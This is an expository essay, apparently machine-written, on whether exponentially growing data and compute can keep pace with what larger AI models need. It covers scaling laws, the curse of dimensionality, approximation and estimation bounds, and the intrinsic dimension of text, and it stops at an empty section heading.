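# Whether growth in data and compute can keep up with what ever larger AI models need

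## The claim that growing resources will be enough

Most current AI systems are approximators, which are adjustable functions that engineers fit to examples until they imitate a function nobody can write down, such as the one that maps the start of a sentence to the words likely to follow. The approximator is usually a large neural network, and much of the recent progress in AI has come from making the network larger and fitting it to more examples on more computers. Many forecasts assume that data and computing power will keep growing exponentially, and that this growth will make it possible to build networks that imitate ever more complicated functions. A counterargument is the curse of dimensionality, which means that the number of examples needed to learn an arbitrary function grows exponentially with the number of input variables. To compare the two growth rates, we first need to define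 their units.

### What a training run costs and what it buys

A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and N is how many of them it has. A language model reads text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and D is the number of tokens it reads in training. Engineers count the work in FLOP, one FLOP being a single arithmetic operation on real numbers. For a standard "dense" language model, which uses all its parameters on every token, the training compute C follows from the other two:

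C ≈ 6 × N × D

The factor of six comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The network does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to predict the next token, which makes two operations. Working back from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

*UberWeb* (2026) lists Qwen3-8B, an openly available Chinese model, with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²), or about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Parameter count alone is a poor guide to training compute. Chinchilla, the model from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), has 70 billion parameters, almost nine times as many, but it was trained on only 1.4 trillion tokens and used about a third of the compute.

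The formula 6ND is a good approximation. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss model with 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens, instead counts all the major operations and arrives at 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 7% more than 6ND gives. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, N includes only the active parameters. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters in total, of which 13 billion are active, so its N is 13 billion.

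More compute lowers a model's loss, which is the average error of its predictions on text it has not seen. At each position, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0 if that probability was 1, about 0.69 if it was 0.5, and about 2.3 if it was 0.1. The average can't reach zero because text is partly unpredictable. Many place names could follow "she moved to", for example. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore split the loss into a floor, which is the unpredictability of natural text itself, and two amounts that shrink as N and D grow. Everything above the floor is excess loss. If the floor were 1.5 and a model's loss were 2.0, its excess loss would be 0.5, and halving that would only lower the total to 1.75.

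### The argument and the condition it leaves out

With these terms the argument fits into three premises and a conclusion:

1. A larger approximator can fit more complex functions.
2. Fitting a larger approximator takes more data and more compute.
3. The supplies of data and compute both grow exponentially.
4. So ever more complex functions come within reach.

A supply grows exponentially when it increases by the same factor in each equal period of time. If it doubles every year, it is about 1,000 times as large after ten years and about a million times as large after twenty. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so this supply grows by about three orders of magnitude a decade.

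A power law relates two quantities so that multiplying one by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. For example, doubling the side of a square quadruples its area, because the exponent is 2. The exponents for language models are far smaller. When Kaplan and colleagues doubled the number of parameters, with ample data, the loss fell to 0.95 of its previous value. At that rate, halving the loss takes about 13 doublings, or roughly 9,000 times the parameters.

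Nothing in the premises fixes how much more data and compute a more complex function takes, and the conclusion hangs on exactly that. Suppose functions come in levels of complexity, numbered k, and compare three ways in which the resources for level k might grow:

| Resources that level k takes | Level reached with 10⁶ units | With 10¹² | With 10¹⁸ | With 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k² | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion | 1 trillion |
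| k²⁰ | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.9 | 15.8 |
| 10ᵏ | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |

The pattern along each row matters, since levels in different rows aren't comparable. A supply that doubles every year takes about twenty years to move one column to the right. If needs grow as k², that move multiplies the level by a thousand. If they grow as k²⁰, it doubles the level. If they grow as 10ᵏ, as in the bottom row, it adds six, however high the level already is. For the level in that row to start at 1 and double every year, resources would have to grow from 10 to 100, to 10,000, to 100 million, to 10¹⁶, and no exponential supply keeps up with that. So for any given pace of progress, the conclusion follows only if needs at that pace grow no faster than supply.

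Exponential growth in the physical world eventually stops. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the textbook example of bacteria, which multiply until they reach the side of the dish. If the supply of data and compute did grow exponentially forever, it would eventually exceed any finite need, so "ever more complex" would still be true, though perhaps not useful.

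The condition also has to hold for data and compute separately. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss improves predictably when model size and dataset size increase together, but that returns diminish when one is held fixed while the other increases. More chips would therefore not make up for a shortage of text, at least not for long.

### Who has argued for it

The best-known earlier version of this argument is Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), though it hardly mentions data. No proponent has put the argument in quite the form discussed here. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation beat methods that build in human knowledge. His reason is that the cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially, while researchers work as though it were constant. He writes that search and learning "seem to scale arbitrarily". In 1997, a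 program using deep search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods had already beaten methods that relied on hand-built knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

This history is good evidence about how general methods compare with hand-built ones, but much weaker evidence about how much data and compute the next improvement will need. Two of the cases are board games, where a program can play itself to produce as many training examples as computing time allows.

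Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made the bolder claim in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay about OpenAI's language model GPT-3. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor, and could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to. Under the strong form of the hypothesis, researchers who have an architecture that scales can simply train ever larger networks, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on enough varied data. Branwen attributes to the laboratory DeepMind a weaker form, in which scale matters but people still have to find the right algorithms piece by piece.

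The essay also explains why small reductions in loss might matter a lot. A model that always picks the right pronoun beats one that guesses between "he" and "she" by less than 0.02 bits per character, but any reader would notice the difference. Improvements in logic and common sense would reduce the loss by even less. Branwen had doubted this line of thought for years, partly because it "might require more text than exists", but GPT-3 changed his mind. GPT-3 could show that there had been enough text so far, but it didn't settle whether there would be enough for the next several orders of magnitude of growth.

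Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, dates his version of the claim to 2017 and calls it the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He told Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that clever techniques matter little compared with raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and numerical stability. He still holds this view, and says that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards, now shows the same steady returns as training on text. Patel raised an objection that he tentatively attributed to Sutton, that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and compute, so the companies are scaling the wrong thing. Amodei partly agreed, saying that models train on trillions of tokens and that no person sees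 that many words. He called this a genuine puzzle but guessed that it doesn't matter, since training may also be doing some of what evolution did for people.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave the most compact statement of this claim in *Three Observations*, a blog post from February 2025. He wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" used to train and run it, chiefly training compute, data and the compute used for answering. The logarithm of a number counts its factors of ten, so under this rule each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, as in the bottom row of the table. If resources grow exponentially, intelligence rises in a straight line.

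Altman's argument for more investment needs more than the logarithmic rule, so he also claims that the economic value of linearly rising intelligence is "super-exponential". He gives no figures to support this. The logarithmic rule is also hard to test, except through particular benchmarks, because intelligence has no agreed unit.

### Growth in resources and growth in results

The philosopher Toby Ord sees the same curves as bad news. His *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) points out that GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each a noticeable leap over the model before, and that each took about 70 times as much compute. OpenAI's chart for its reasoning model o1 shows accuracy on competition mathematics rising in a neat line, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so equal gains require ever larger increases in compute. In most of computer science, needing exponentially more resources for linear gains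 is a sign that a method is close to brute force.

The power law that Kaplan and colleagues measured is, in principle, gentler than that. Ord uses the reciprocal of loss as a measure of accuracy and finds that compute must grow as the 20th power of accuracy (the middle row of the table). Halving the loss from 6 to 3 took about a million times the compute. In practice, the two rules are hard to tell apart over a few orders of magnitude, because a 20th root rises by only 12% for each factor of ten. According to Ord, better algorithms have reduced the compute needed at every point on the curve without making the curve less steep.

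A chart of compute against time can therefore rise steeply while a chart of accuracy against compute barely rises. Ord doesn't conclude that the laboratories were foolish. When they started, the largest training runs were so small that a big company could still afford a thousandfold increase, and the potential reward was enormous. Financial returns may also rise much faster than accuracy, as Altman claims they do. That would affect whether firms keep paying for larger models, but not how much data or compute it takes to learn a harder function.

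### Limits that ought to have stopped the growth

AI models have kept growing despite several obstacles that one might reasonably have expected to stop them. *Emerging trends* (Church, 2022), an essay on why deep networks "thrive on scale", lists five: budgets, the limits of phones and other devices that have to run the models, the supply of training data, overfitting (a model with too many parameters memorises its examples and fails on new ones), and the curse of dimensionality. None had stopped the growth by then, and Church described it as "out of control".

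Church explains some of the five convincingly. Companies train a huge network once and then compress it, so that it fits on a phone and costs less to run. Large networks also overfit far less than classical statistics would suggest. Church admits that people of his generation, who learned that a model needs more observations than parameters, find this hard to get used to.

His argument about data is weaker. He infers that data is unlikely to hold back growth because large pretrained models can handle a new task with few or no labelled examples. But those models gained that ability by training on an enormous amount of text, so the demand for data has shifted from labelled examples to raw text and may well have increased.

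Church relies on the mathematician Weinan E when discussing the curse of dimensionality. E divides a network's error into three parts. Approximation error remains even in the best possible network of a given size, estimation error comes from having finite data, and optimisation error comes from imperfect training. E's group has a bound that does not worsen as the number of input variables grows. Church notes that it covers only the approximation error of two-layer networks. The bound does not cover estimation error, which is the part that a shortage of data increases.

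His main remaining evidence is the growth itself, from which he conjectures that networks succeed because of scale, not in spite of it. Continued spending shows that firms found the gains worth the price, at least up to 2022. But they would also have kept spending in the case shown in the bottom row of the table, as long as the next step was still worth its cost.

Sceptics expect added data and compute to stop producing gains. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which TechSpot reported in 2025, 76% of 475 researchers thought it unlikely or very unlikely that adding compute and data to current systems would produce artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human abilities. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Breaking news* (2024) that "there will never be enough data", because networks generalise poorly to cases unlike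 their training examples and the world keeps producing such cases.

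## Why an arbitrary function of many variables needs too much data

The sceptics are provably right that there will never be enough data for one kind of task, learning a function of many variables when we know only how smooth it is. The American mathematician Richard Bellman named this difficulty the curse of dimensionality in the 1950s, while working on dynamic programming, a method that finds the best sequence of decisions by working backwards from the last one. The method has to evaluate every combination of values of the variables that describe a situation, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables.

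### Covering the space with examples

Suppose the price of a house depended only on its floor area. Ten sales, spread evenly from small houses to large ones, would give a fair idea of how price varies with area. If the price also depended on the age of the house, covering every combination equally well would take a grid of 10 × 10 sales, and a third variable would raise that to 1,000. For d variables the grid has 10ᵈ points. Qwen3-8B's 36 trillion training tokens would fill such a grid for 13 variables but not for 14, even if every token counted as a separate example. A colour image of only 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 variables, three for each pixel.

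Even a full grid helps only if the function changes gradually between the points. If it can change abruptly, the learner has to see every possible input. An arbitrary function of d yes-or-no variables has 2ᵈ possible inputs, and knowing the output for some of them doesn't help predict the output for the rest, so a learner that has seen half of them can only guess at the other half.

Smoothness therefore has to come into any estimate of how much a learner needs. For the number of parameters, N, Poggio (2026), in *A Perspective*, gives the classical formula:

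N ≈ ε^(−d/s)

Here ε is the largest error allowed anywhere in the region of interest, d is the number of input variables, and s measures smoothness as the number of the function's derivatives that stay within fixed limits. Setting s = 1 limits only the slope, while s = 2 also limits the curvature. The formula leaves out a constant factor.

The formula comes from dividing the region into small cubes with sides of length h. If the function's slope is limited, a single constant value for each cube is wrong by at most about h, so h has to be about ε. That makes 1/ε cubes along each side of the region and (1/ε)ᵈ cubes in total. If the function is smoother, a polynomial in each cube is wrong by only about hˢ, so the cubes can have larger sides, of length ε^(1/s), and the total falls to (1/ε)^(d/s).

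In Poggio's example, approximating a function of 1,000 variables with smoothness s = 1 to an error of 0.1 takes about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ parameters. Raising s to 100 would cut that factor to 10¹⁰, but the constant multiplying it would become enormous, because a polynomial of degree 99 in 1,000 variables has more than 10¹⁴⁰ coefficients. The formula applies only to methods that use nothing about the function's structure except its smoothness.

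The corresponding result for data comes from the statistician Charles Stone. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, considered a learner that has n examples, each pairing an input with a noisy measurement of the output. The best possible squared error, averaged over the region, falls as

squared error ≈ n^(−2s/(2s+d))

Some method achieves this rate, and no method can beat it for every function of smoothness s.

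The exponent comes from balancing two errors. With cubes of side h, about n × hᵈ examples land in each cube, and averaging them leaves a squared error of about 1/(n × hᵈ) from noise. The polynomial in each cube adds a squared error of about h^(2s), because it doesn't match the function exactly. Smaller cubes reduce the second error but increase the first, because each cube holds fewer examples. The total is lowest when the two errors are about equal, which happens when h is about n^(−1/(2s+d)). Putting that value into h^(2s) gives Stone's rate.

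Halving the squared error therefore multiplies the data by 2^(1 + d/(2s)). For s = 2 this gives:

| Input variables | Data needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 times as much |
| 10 | 11 times |
| 20 | 64 times |
| 50 | 12,000 times |
| 100 | 67 million times |

These figures are for the squared error. Halving the error itself means cutting the squared error to a quarter, which takes 128 times the data for 10 variables and about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ times for 100. Even without any measurement noise, the multiple for 100 variables in the table would only fall from 67 million to 34 million, because the examples would still have to cover the region.

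Statisticians have shown that deep neural networks of a suitable design, fitted by least squares, match Stone's rate, so in this setting they are as good as any method can be. But *Robust nonparametric regression based on deep ReLU neural networks* (2023) notes that, under these results, networks still suffer from the curse of dimensionality unless one assumes more about the function.

### What universal approximation leaves open

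People sometimes answer this argument with the universal approximation theorem. George Cybenko, Ken-ichi Funahashi, and Kurt Hornik with two colleagues proved versions of it in 1989. The theorem says that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any error above zero, there is a neural network with a single hidden layer that stays within that error of the function everywhere in the region. It holds for nearly every kind of artificial neuron in use.

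The theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists but does not limit its size. One way to build such a network is to use groups of neurons that each produce a bump, meaning an output that is high near one point and close to zero elsewhere. If there is a bump at every point of a grid, and each bump's height matches the function's value there, the sum of the bumps approximates the function. With ten grid points for each of d variables, this takes 10ᵈ bumps. For 100 variables, that is 10¹⁰⁰ bumps, too many for any computer to store.

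The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the right parameters or an upper limit on how many examples are needed to find them, and it doesn't cover inputs outside the chosen region. It shows that networks as a class are flexible enough, which is the first premise of the argument for growth, but not what resources that flexibility requires.

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, separates these questions in the same way. He argues that many objections to language models sound like claims about what a network can represent. Since networks can represent so much, the real dispute is usually over whether they can learn it from a feasible amount of data.

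Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, list the theorem among the main replies to their view that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, and they reject it. They are right that it doesn't settle the matter, but its gaps don't support impossibility either. The theorem doesn't specify how large the network must be, so a small one could be enough. Landgrebe and Smith base their own case on a different claim, that no model we can build captures the behaviour of systems as complex as human beings.

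### Exponential supply against exponential need

If learning an arbitrary function takes 10ᵈ examples, each new variable multiplies the need by ten. A supply that multiplies by g every year then pays for log₁₀ g extra variables a year:

| Growth of the supply per year | Time to afford one more variable | Extra variables after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.03× (roughly, human-written text) | 78 years | 0.13 |
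| 2× | 3.3 years | 3 |
| 5× (roughly, training compute) | 1.4 years | 7 |
| 100× | 6 months | 20 |

Data grows more slowly than compute, so it limits how many variables can be handled. Even if both grew fivefold a year, reaching the 3,072 variables of the small image would take about 4,400 years. A coarser grid with two points per variable would allow 2.3 more variables a year at fivefold annual growth, or one more every 23 years at 3% annual growth, but the number of variables would still rise only linearly.

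Stone's formula leads to the same conclusion. *Factor Augmented Sparse Throughput Deep ReLU Neural Networks for High Dimensional Regression* (2022) points out that if the number of variables grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples, the bound on the error does not shrink to zero. When data grows exponentially, its logarithm grows at a steady rate, so adding variables at a steady rate can use up all the growth in data without improving accuracy.

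The outlook is better if the number of variables stays fixed. The amount of data needed is then a power law in the error, so exponential growth in data halves the squared error at regular intervals. With s = 2 and 10 variables, the interval is about a year and a half if data grows fivefold a year, and 82 years if it grows by 3% a year. With 100 variables, the intervals are 11 and 610 years, respectively.

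Growth in data and compute therefore can't overcome the curse of dimensionality for arbitrary functions. Yet neural networks learn some functions of thousands of variables, such as the one that maps a photograph to the name of the object in it. Unlike arbitrary functions, these must have some structure that reduces the data needed to learn them.

### Whether learning from human behaviour is intractable

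Learning can also take too much computing time, even with plenty of examples. Suppose we know that some program of at most K bits produces the right answers. There are fewer than 2^(K+1) programs that short, and each example rules out some of the wrong ones. A number of examples roughly proportional to K is enough to leave only good candidates, however many input variables there are. But trying the programs one by one takes time exponential in K.

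*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) argues that no shortcut exists for learning to behave like a person. In its thought experiment, an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, can sample as many examples as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The data contains no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. She also knows that a suitable program exists.

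Each situation x is a string of d bits. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than K bits, that meets this condition for randomly drawn situations:

Pr[A(x) is something a person might do in x] ≥ chance + γ

Chance is the success rate of picking a behaviour at random. The margin γ can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of d. Ingenia only has to succeed with a probability that can be similarly small. The claim is that this task is intractable, meaning that no method can do it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of d.

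The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver can draw samples, each an input string with a one-bit answer, and must decide which of two cases holds. Either some efficient program of limited size predicts the answer perfectly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling the two cases apart is intractable, even though they are so different.

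Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. The solver could run it on samples from the puzzle, test the resulting program on fresh samples, repeat this a reasonable number of times and keep the best program. The solver would then answer "perfect" if that program clearly beat a coin toss and "chance" otherwise. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so the fast method can't exist.

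Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that claims of inevitable human-level AI are false, and that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy". They regard Ingenia's difficulty as a lower bound on what real engineers face, because real engineers have messier data.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) accepts the reduction as a statement about arbitrary data but denies that it covers human behaviour. Guerzhoy points out that the informal problem is about pairs of situations and human responses, while the proof needs a method that works on any distribution a fast program can sample from. Human behaviour is much more restricted. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess.

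The mathematics of the proof stays the same if you replace human behaviour with the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The proof would then show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. It would even show that a machine can't learn to tell dark images from bright ones. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because puzzles of that general type are hard in the worst case.

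This objection also undermines the lower bound. Ingenia's problem is easier than the real one because its data is clean, but harder because a solution must work for every possible distribution. Nobody has shown which effect is larger.

Guerzhoy doubts that the proof can be repaired by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, so records of their behaviour must include some functions that are too hard to learn. A cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a way designed to be impractical to reverse, would be an example. People's working memory is small, so they do long calculations on paper, and if the data includes the written steps, the function may become much easier to learn. If the data also includes the algorithm's code, the learning problem probably becomes tractable. Leaving out a secret key would make the answers unpredictable, but that would reveal little about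 whether machines can learn to think like people.

The post *10 quick takes about AGI* gives a general reply to complexity arguments, which is that a solver can often get round a hard general problem with approximations, heuristics or regularities in the particular case. Approximation doesn't get round the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues, which already covers programs that barely beat chance. Regularities do help, and Guerzhoy's objection relies on them. Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* objects that complexity arguments ignore constant factors and the option of adding resources. That objection is fair when a problem is only moderately hard, but adding resources makes little difference when the amount needed really does grow exponentially.

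Guerzhoy's further argument seems weaker. Intractability results like this one depend on unproved assumptions such as P ≠ NP, which roughly means that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Guerzhoy argues that if no physical process could tractably produce beings with human-level language, then their appearance on Earth was either an exponentially unlikely accident or a sign that P = NP. But evolution didn't learn from samples of human behaviour, so it could have been a feasible route to human-level language even if Ingenia's is not.

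The practical conclusions of van Rooij and colleagues are also too strong. They say that existing systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard. But a language model with a loss of 3 typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 5%, whereas a random choice among 50,000 tokens would give it 0.002%. They also say that AI will remain "wrong in exponentially many situations", but this can be true of a very reliable system. There are about 10³⁰ possible situations if each is described by 100 bits, so a program that fails in one in a million still fails in about 10²⁴ of them.

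None of this refutes the theorem, because it describes how the computation needed grows as situations become longer, not performance at any particular length. If the usual assumptions of complexity theory hold, the theorem shows that no fast method can learn every function that an efficient program could compute. This limit applies to every future algorithm, and more chips would only push it back slightly.

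Drawing a conclusion about human-level AI from this requires specifying the tasks. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves that an agent that does badly on some task can't be competent across all possible mixtures of tasks. Its expected score is a weighted average of its scores on individual tasks, so whoever chooses the weights can put all the weight on its worst task. Anyone who claims that an agent has or lacks general ability therefore has to specify the mixture. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and a proof either way would need a precise mathematical description of that behaviour, which nobody has.

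## Structure in real tasks that reduces the data needed

Stone's rate applies when all we know about a function is how smooth it is. Theorists have proved much better rates by also assuming that the function has little high-frequency detail, that its inputs vary in only a few independent directions, or that it consists of many small steps that each use a few variables. Each of these assumptions removes the number of input variables from the exponent, although that number can still appear elsewhere.

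### Functions with little high-frequency detail

We can write almost any function as a sum of waves, each with a direction, a frequency and a strength. The statistician Andrew Barron studied functions for which this quantity is finite:

C = the sum, over all the waves, of strength × frequency

Strictly, C is an integral over the function's Fourier transform, and mathematicians call it the first Fourier moment. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that a network with one hidden layer of m neurons can reach

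squared error ≈ C²/m

up to a factor that depends on the size of the region. The number of input variables, d, does not affect the rate, so doubling the neurons halves the bound whether there are ten variables or 10,000. Each neuron has d + 2 parameters, so the total number of parameters only grows in proportion to d.

The proof treats the function as an average over a very large collection of possible neurons. If you draw m of them at random and average their outputs, the expected squared error is the variance of a single draw divided by m. The accuracy of an opinion poll likewise depends on how many people the pollster asks and hardly at all on the size of the country. The neurons have to be chosen to suit the function, however. Barron also showed that methods which fix their m building blocks in advance, and adjust only how much of each to add, can't guarantee a squared error better than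 about m^(−2/d), where d is the number of input variables. With 100 variables, halving that error takes about 10¹⁵ times as many blocks.

Barron's *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks* (1994) gives the corresponding result for data. With n examples, the squared error is at most about C × √(d log n / n), so halving it takes slightly more than four times the data. At Stone's rate, halving it for 100 variables took 67 million times the data, even with limits on both slope and curvature. Barron's result also covers estimation error, unlike the bound that Church relied on. But it assumes that training finds a suitable network, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that Barron's approximation theorem only guarantees that one exists.

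The bigger problem is C itself, which can grow with the number of variables. For a bell curve of standard width in d dimensions, C is only about √d, or 10 for 100 variables. But take the function

√2 cos x₁ × √2 cos x₂ × … × √2 cos x_d

whose average square is exactly 1 over full cycles. Multiplied out, it is a sum of 2ᵈ waves, and C² comes to d × 2ᵈ. That is 21 million for 20 variables and about 10³² for 100, so the bound is useless for any network we could build. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, warn that C may depend on the dimension, and *Deep Network with Approximation Error Being Reciprocal of Width* (2020) counts exponential growth in such a constant as an implicit return of the curse.

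A function is guaranteed to have a finite C if it is smooth enough. Barron showed that about d/2 + 2 derivatives are enough, according to *Space-Time Approximation with Shallow Neural Networks in Fourier Lebesgue spaces* (2023). For the small image with 3,072 variables, that means about 1,538 derivatives. A function that smooth would also avoid the curse under Stone's formula, because setting s = d/2 gives a squared error of n^(−1/2), which is Barron's rate for data without the logarithm. Some less smooth functions also have a small C, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that the function from photographs to object names is one of them.

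### Data that varies in few directions

Most settings of the 3,072 variables in a small image look like static. Real photographs are a tiny, orderly subset of the possible images. If you photograph a cup on a turntable, the angle of the turntable determines the whole picture, so the photographs lie along a curve in the 3,072-dimensional space. Mathematicians call such a curve, or a curved surface of any dimension, a manifold. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which the data varies, which is one for the cup.

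Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, argue that the intrinsic dimension of the data, called d from here on, determines how fast a network improves with size. They use the argument behind the classical formula, except that the small cubes only have to cover the manifold. A network with N parameters has about N cubes, so each cube has sides of length h ≈ N^(−1/d). Networks with ReLU neurons, a common type, compute functions made of straight pieces, which corresponds to s = 2. The error in each cube is therefore about h², and the squared error is about h⁴, or N^(−4/d). A language model's excess loss shrinks at the same rate, because it is proportional to the squared error in the model's probabilities when they are close to correct.

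Halving the excess loss requires 2^(d/4) times as many parameters, which is 32 for d = 20, 1,024 for d = 40, and 34 million for d = 100.

A similar argument applies to data. With D training examples on the d-dimensional manifold, the distance from a new input to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d). In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) prove that the loss falls at least as fast as this distance. They expect it to fall as about D^(−4/d) when the network accurately approximates the target function with linear pieces. They call this regime "resolution-limited" because more data or more parameters let the network distinguish finer detail.

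Bahri and colleagues also describe a much faster "variance-limited" regime. As a small network trains on more data, its loss approaches the lowest its size allows, and the remaining gap shrinks as 1/D whatever the dimension. But the loss then levels off, and reducing it further takes a larger network. Sustained progress therefore depends on the slower, resolution-limited rates.

Sharma and Kaplan's theory fits best in experiments where they controlled the dimension. They trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate randomly initialised "teacher" networks with between 2 and 19 input features, using an unlimited supply of fresh inputs. They measured the exponent α from the students' losses, and the dimension d separately from the activity of the students' last hidden layer. The measured d was close to 4/α in all of these experiments.

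They also tested functions that split into separate parts. When they added the outputs of a three-input teacher and a six-input teacher, the data had about nine dimensions, but 4/α matched the dimension of the larger part alone. A student can learn the two parts separately, so the harder part determines α. For this reason the theory only predicts that α is at least 4/d, with equality for functions with no special structure.

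The results for real images are mixed. For small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Sharma and Kaplan found that 4/α agreed well with the measured dimension. Bahri and colleagues measured how loss fell with data on several standard image collections and found the relationship "less clear" than with teacher and student networks. Merging the classes into broader ones left the exponents unchanged, but adding noise to the images changed them considerably. This fits an explanation based on the geometry of the inputs.

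For language, the theory has passed only a weak test. The exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues measured for model size implies a dimension of 4/0.076, or about 53. Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension of more than 90 in the smallest version of GPT-2. They count this as agreement because the measured exponent is larger than 4/90, but any dimension above 53 would also have agreed. With an exponent of 4/90, halving the loss would take about 6 million times the parameters, compared with about 9,000 times with the measured exponent.

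### How uncertain the dimension of text is

Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, supported the argument with a proof for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They showed that a suitable transformer reaches Stone's rate, up to logarithmic factors, with the intrinsic dimension d in place of the number of variables. They assumed a limit only on the function's slope (s = 1), which gives exponents of 2/(2 + d) for data and 2/d for parameters.

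The predicted data exponent was tested by training models with 125 million parameters on web text, database code and simple synthetic stories, varying the amount of data over three orders of magnitude. The observed exponents were between 0.10 and 0.15, and the predictions were within 0.02 of them. The theory also correctly predicted that the stories would be the easiest to learn.

This is the best evidence so far for the manifold explanation in language, but the agreement is loose. The three exponents differ by at most 0.05, so an error of 0.02 is large. An error of that size also changes how much data is needed, since halving the model's error takes about 1,000 times the data with an exponent of 0.10 and about 320 times with 0.12. Havrilla and Liao also fitted their lines to the whole loss, although the theory concerns only the part above the floor.

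The prediction for model size is less accurate. The estimated dimension of web text, about 15.6, gives an exponent of 0.13, while the measured exponent for GPT-2 is 0.076. Halving the loss would take 220 times the parameters at the predicted exponent and about 9,000 times at the measured one.

Published estimates for text vary so much that they are of little use for forecasting. The last column below applies Havrilla and Liao's formula for data to each estimate:

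| What the researchers measured | Estimated dimension | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens of a single passage (Sharma and Kaplan) | about 7 | 23 times as much |
| Tokens from many passages, 410-million-parameter model (Havrilla and Liao) | 15.6 | 440 times |
| The same text collection, 12.8-billion-parameter model (Havrilla and Liao) | 20.0 | 2,100 times |
| The last token of each of 10,000 passages (Sharma and Kaplan) | over 90 | over 7 × 10¹³ times |

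Havrilla and Liao describe their estimates as fairly stable across models, but the difference between 15.6 and 20.0 changes the predicted need for data almost fivefold.

The measurement method is part of the trouble. The usual estimators of dimension compare the distances from a data point to its nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second-nearest neighbour is typically 2^(1/d) times as far away as the nearest. That ratio is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.035 in 20 and 1.008 in 90, so in high dimensions a tiny distortion in the distances changes the estimate a lot. Sharma and Kaplan found that their method was fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions and usually gave estimates that were too low beyond that.

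The choice of text also affects the estimates. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) describes input diversity as an overlooked source of variation. Havrilla and Liao took 32 tokens from each passage, so some nearest neighbours probably came from the same passage, which may partly explain why their estimates are so much lower than 90.

Text also has no natural distances, so researchers have to measure the vectors that a language model assigns to it. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) cautions that the estimates are sensitive to the choice of model. According to *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026), the measures of dimension in use quantify different properties and need not agree.

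The measured exponents alone don't determine the number of dimensions, because the estimate also depends on how smooth the function is assumed to be. The exponent of 0.076 implies 53 dimensions if the function's curvature is limited, but 26 if only its slope is limited.

Even a reliable estimate would leave out part of what a network has to learn. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* that the network first has to learn the mapping from raw inputs to positions on the manifold. That is easy for the smooth shapes in textbook examples, but real data is often less regular, and it is still unknown whether networks can learn such mappings efficiently in general.

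### Functions built from small steps

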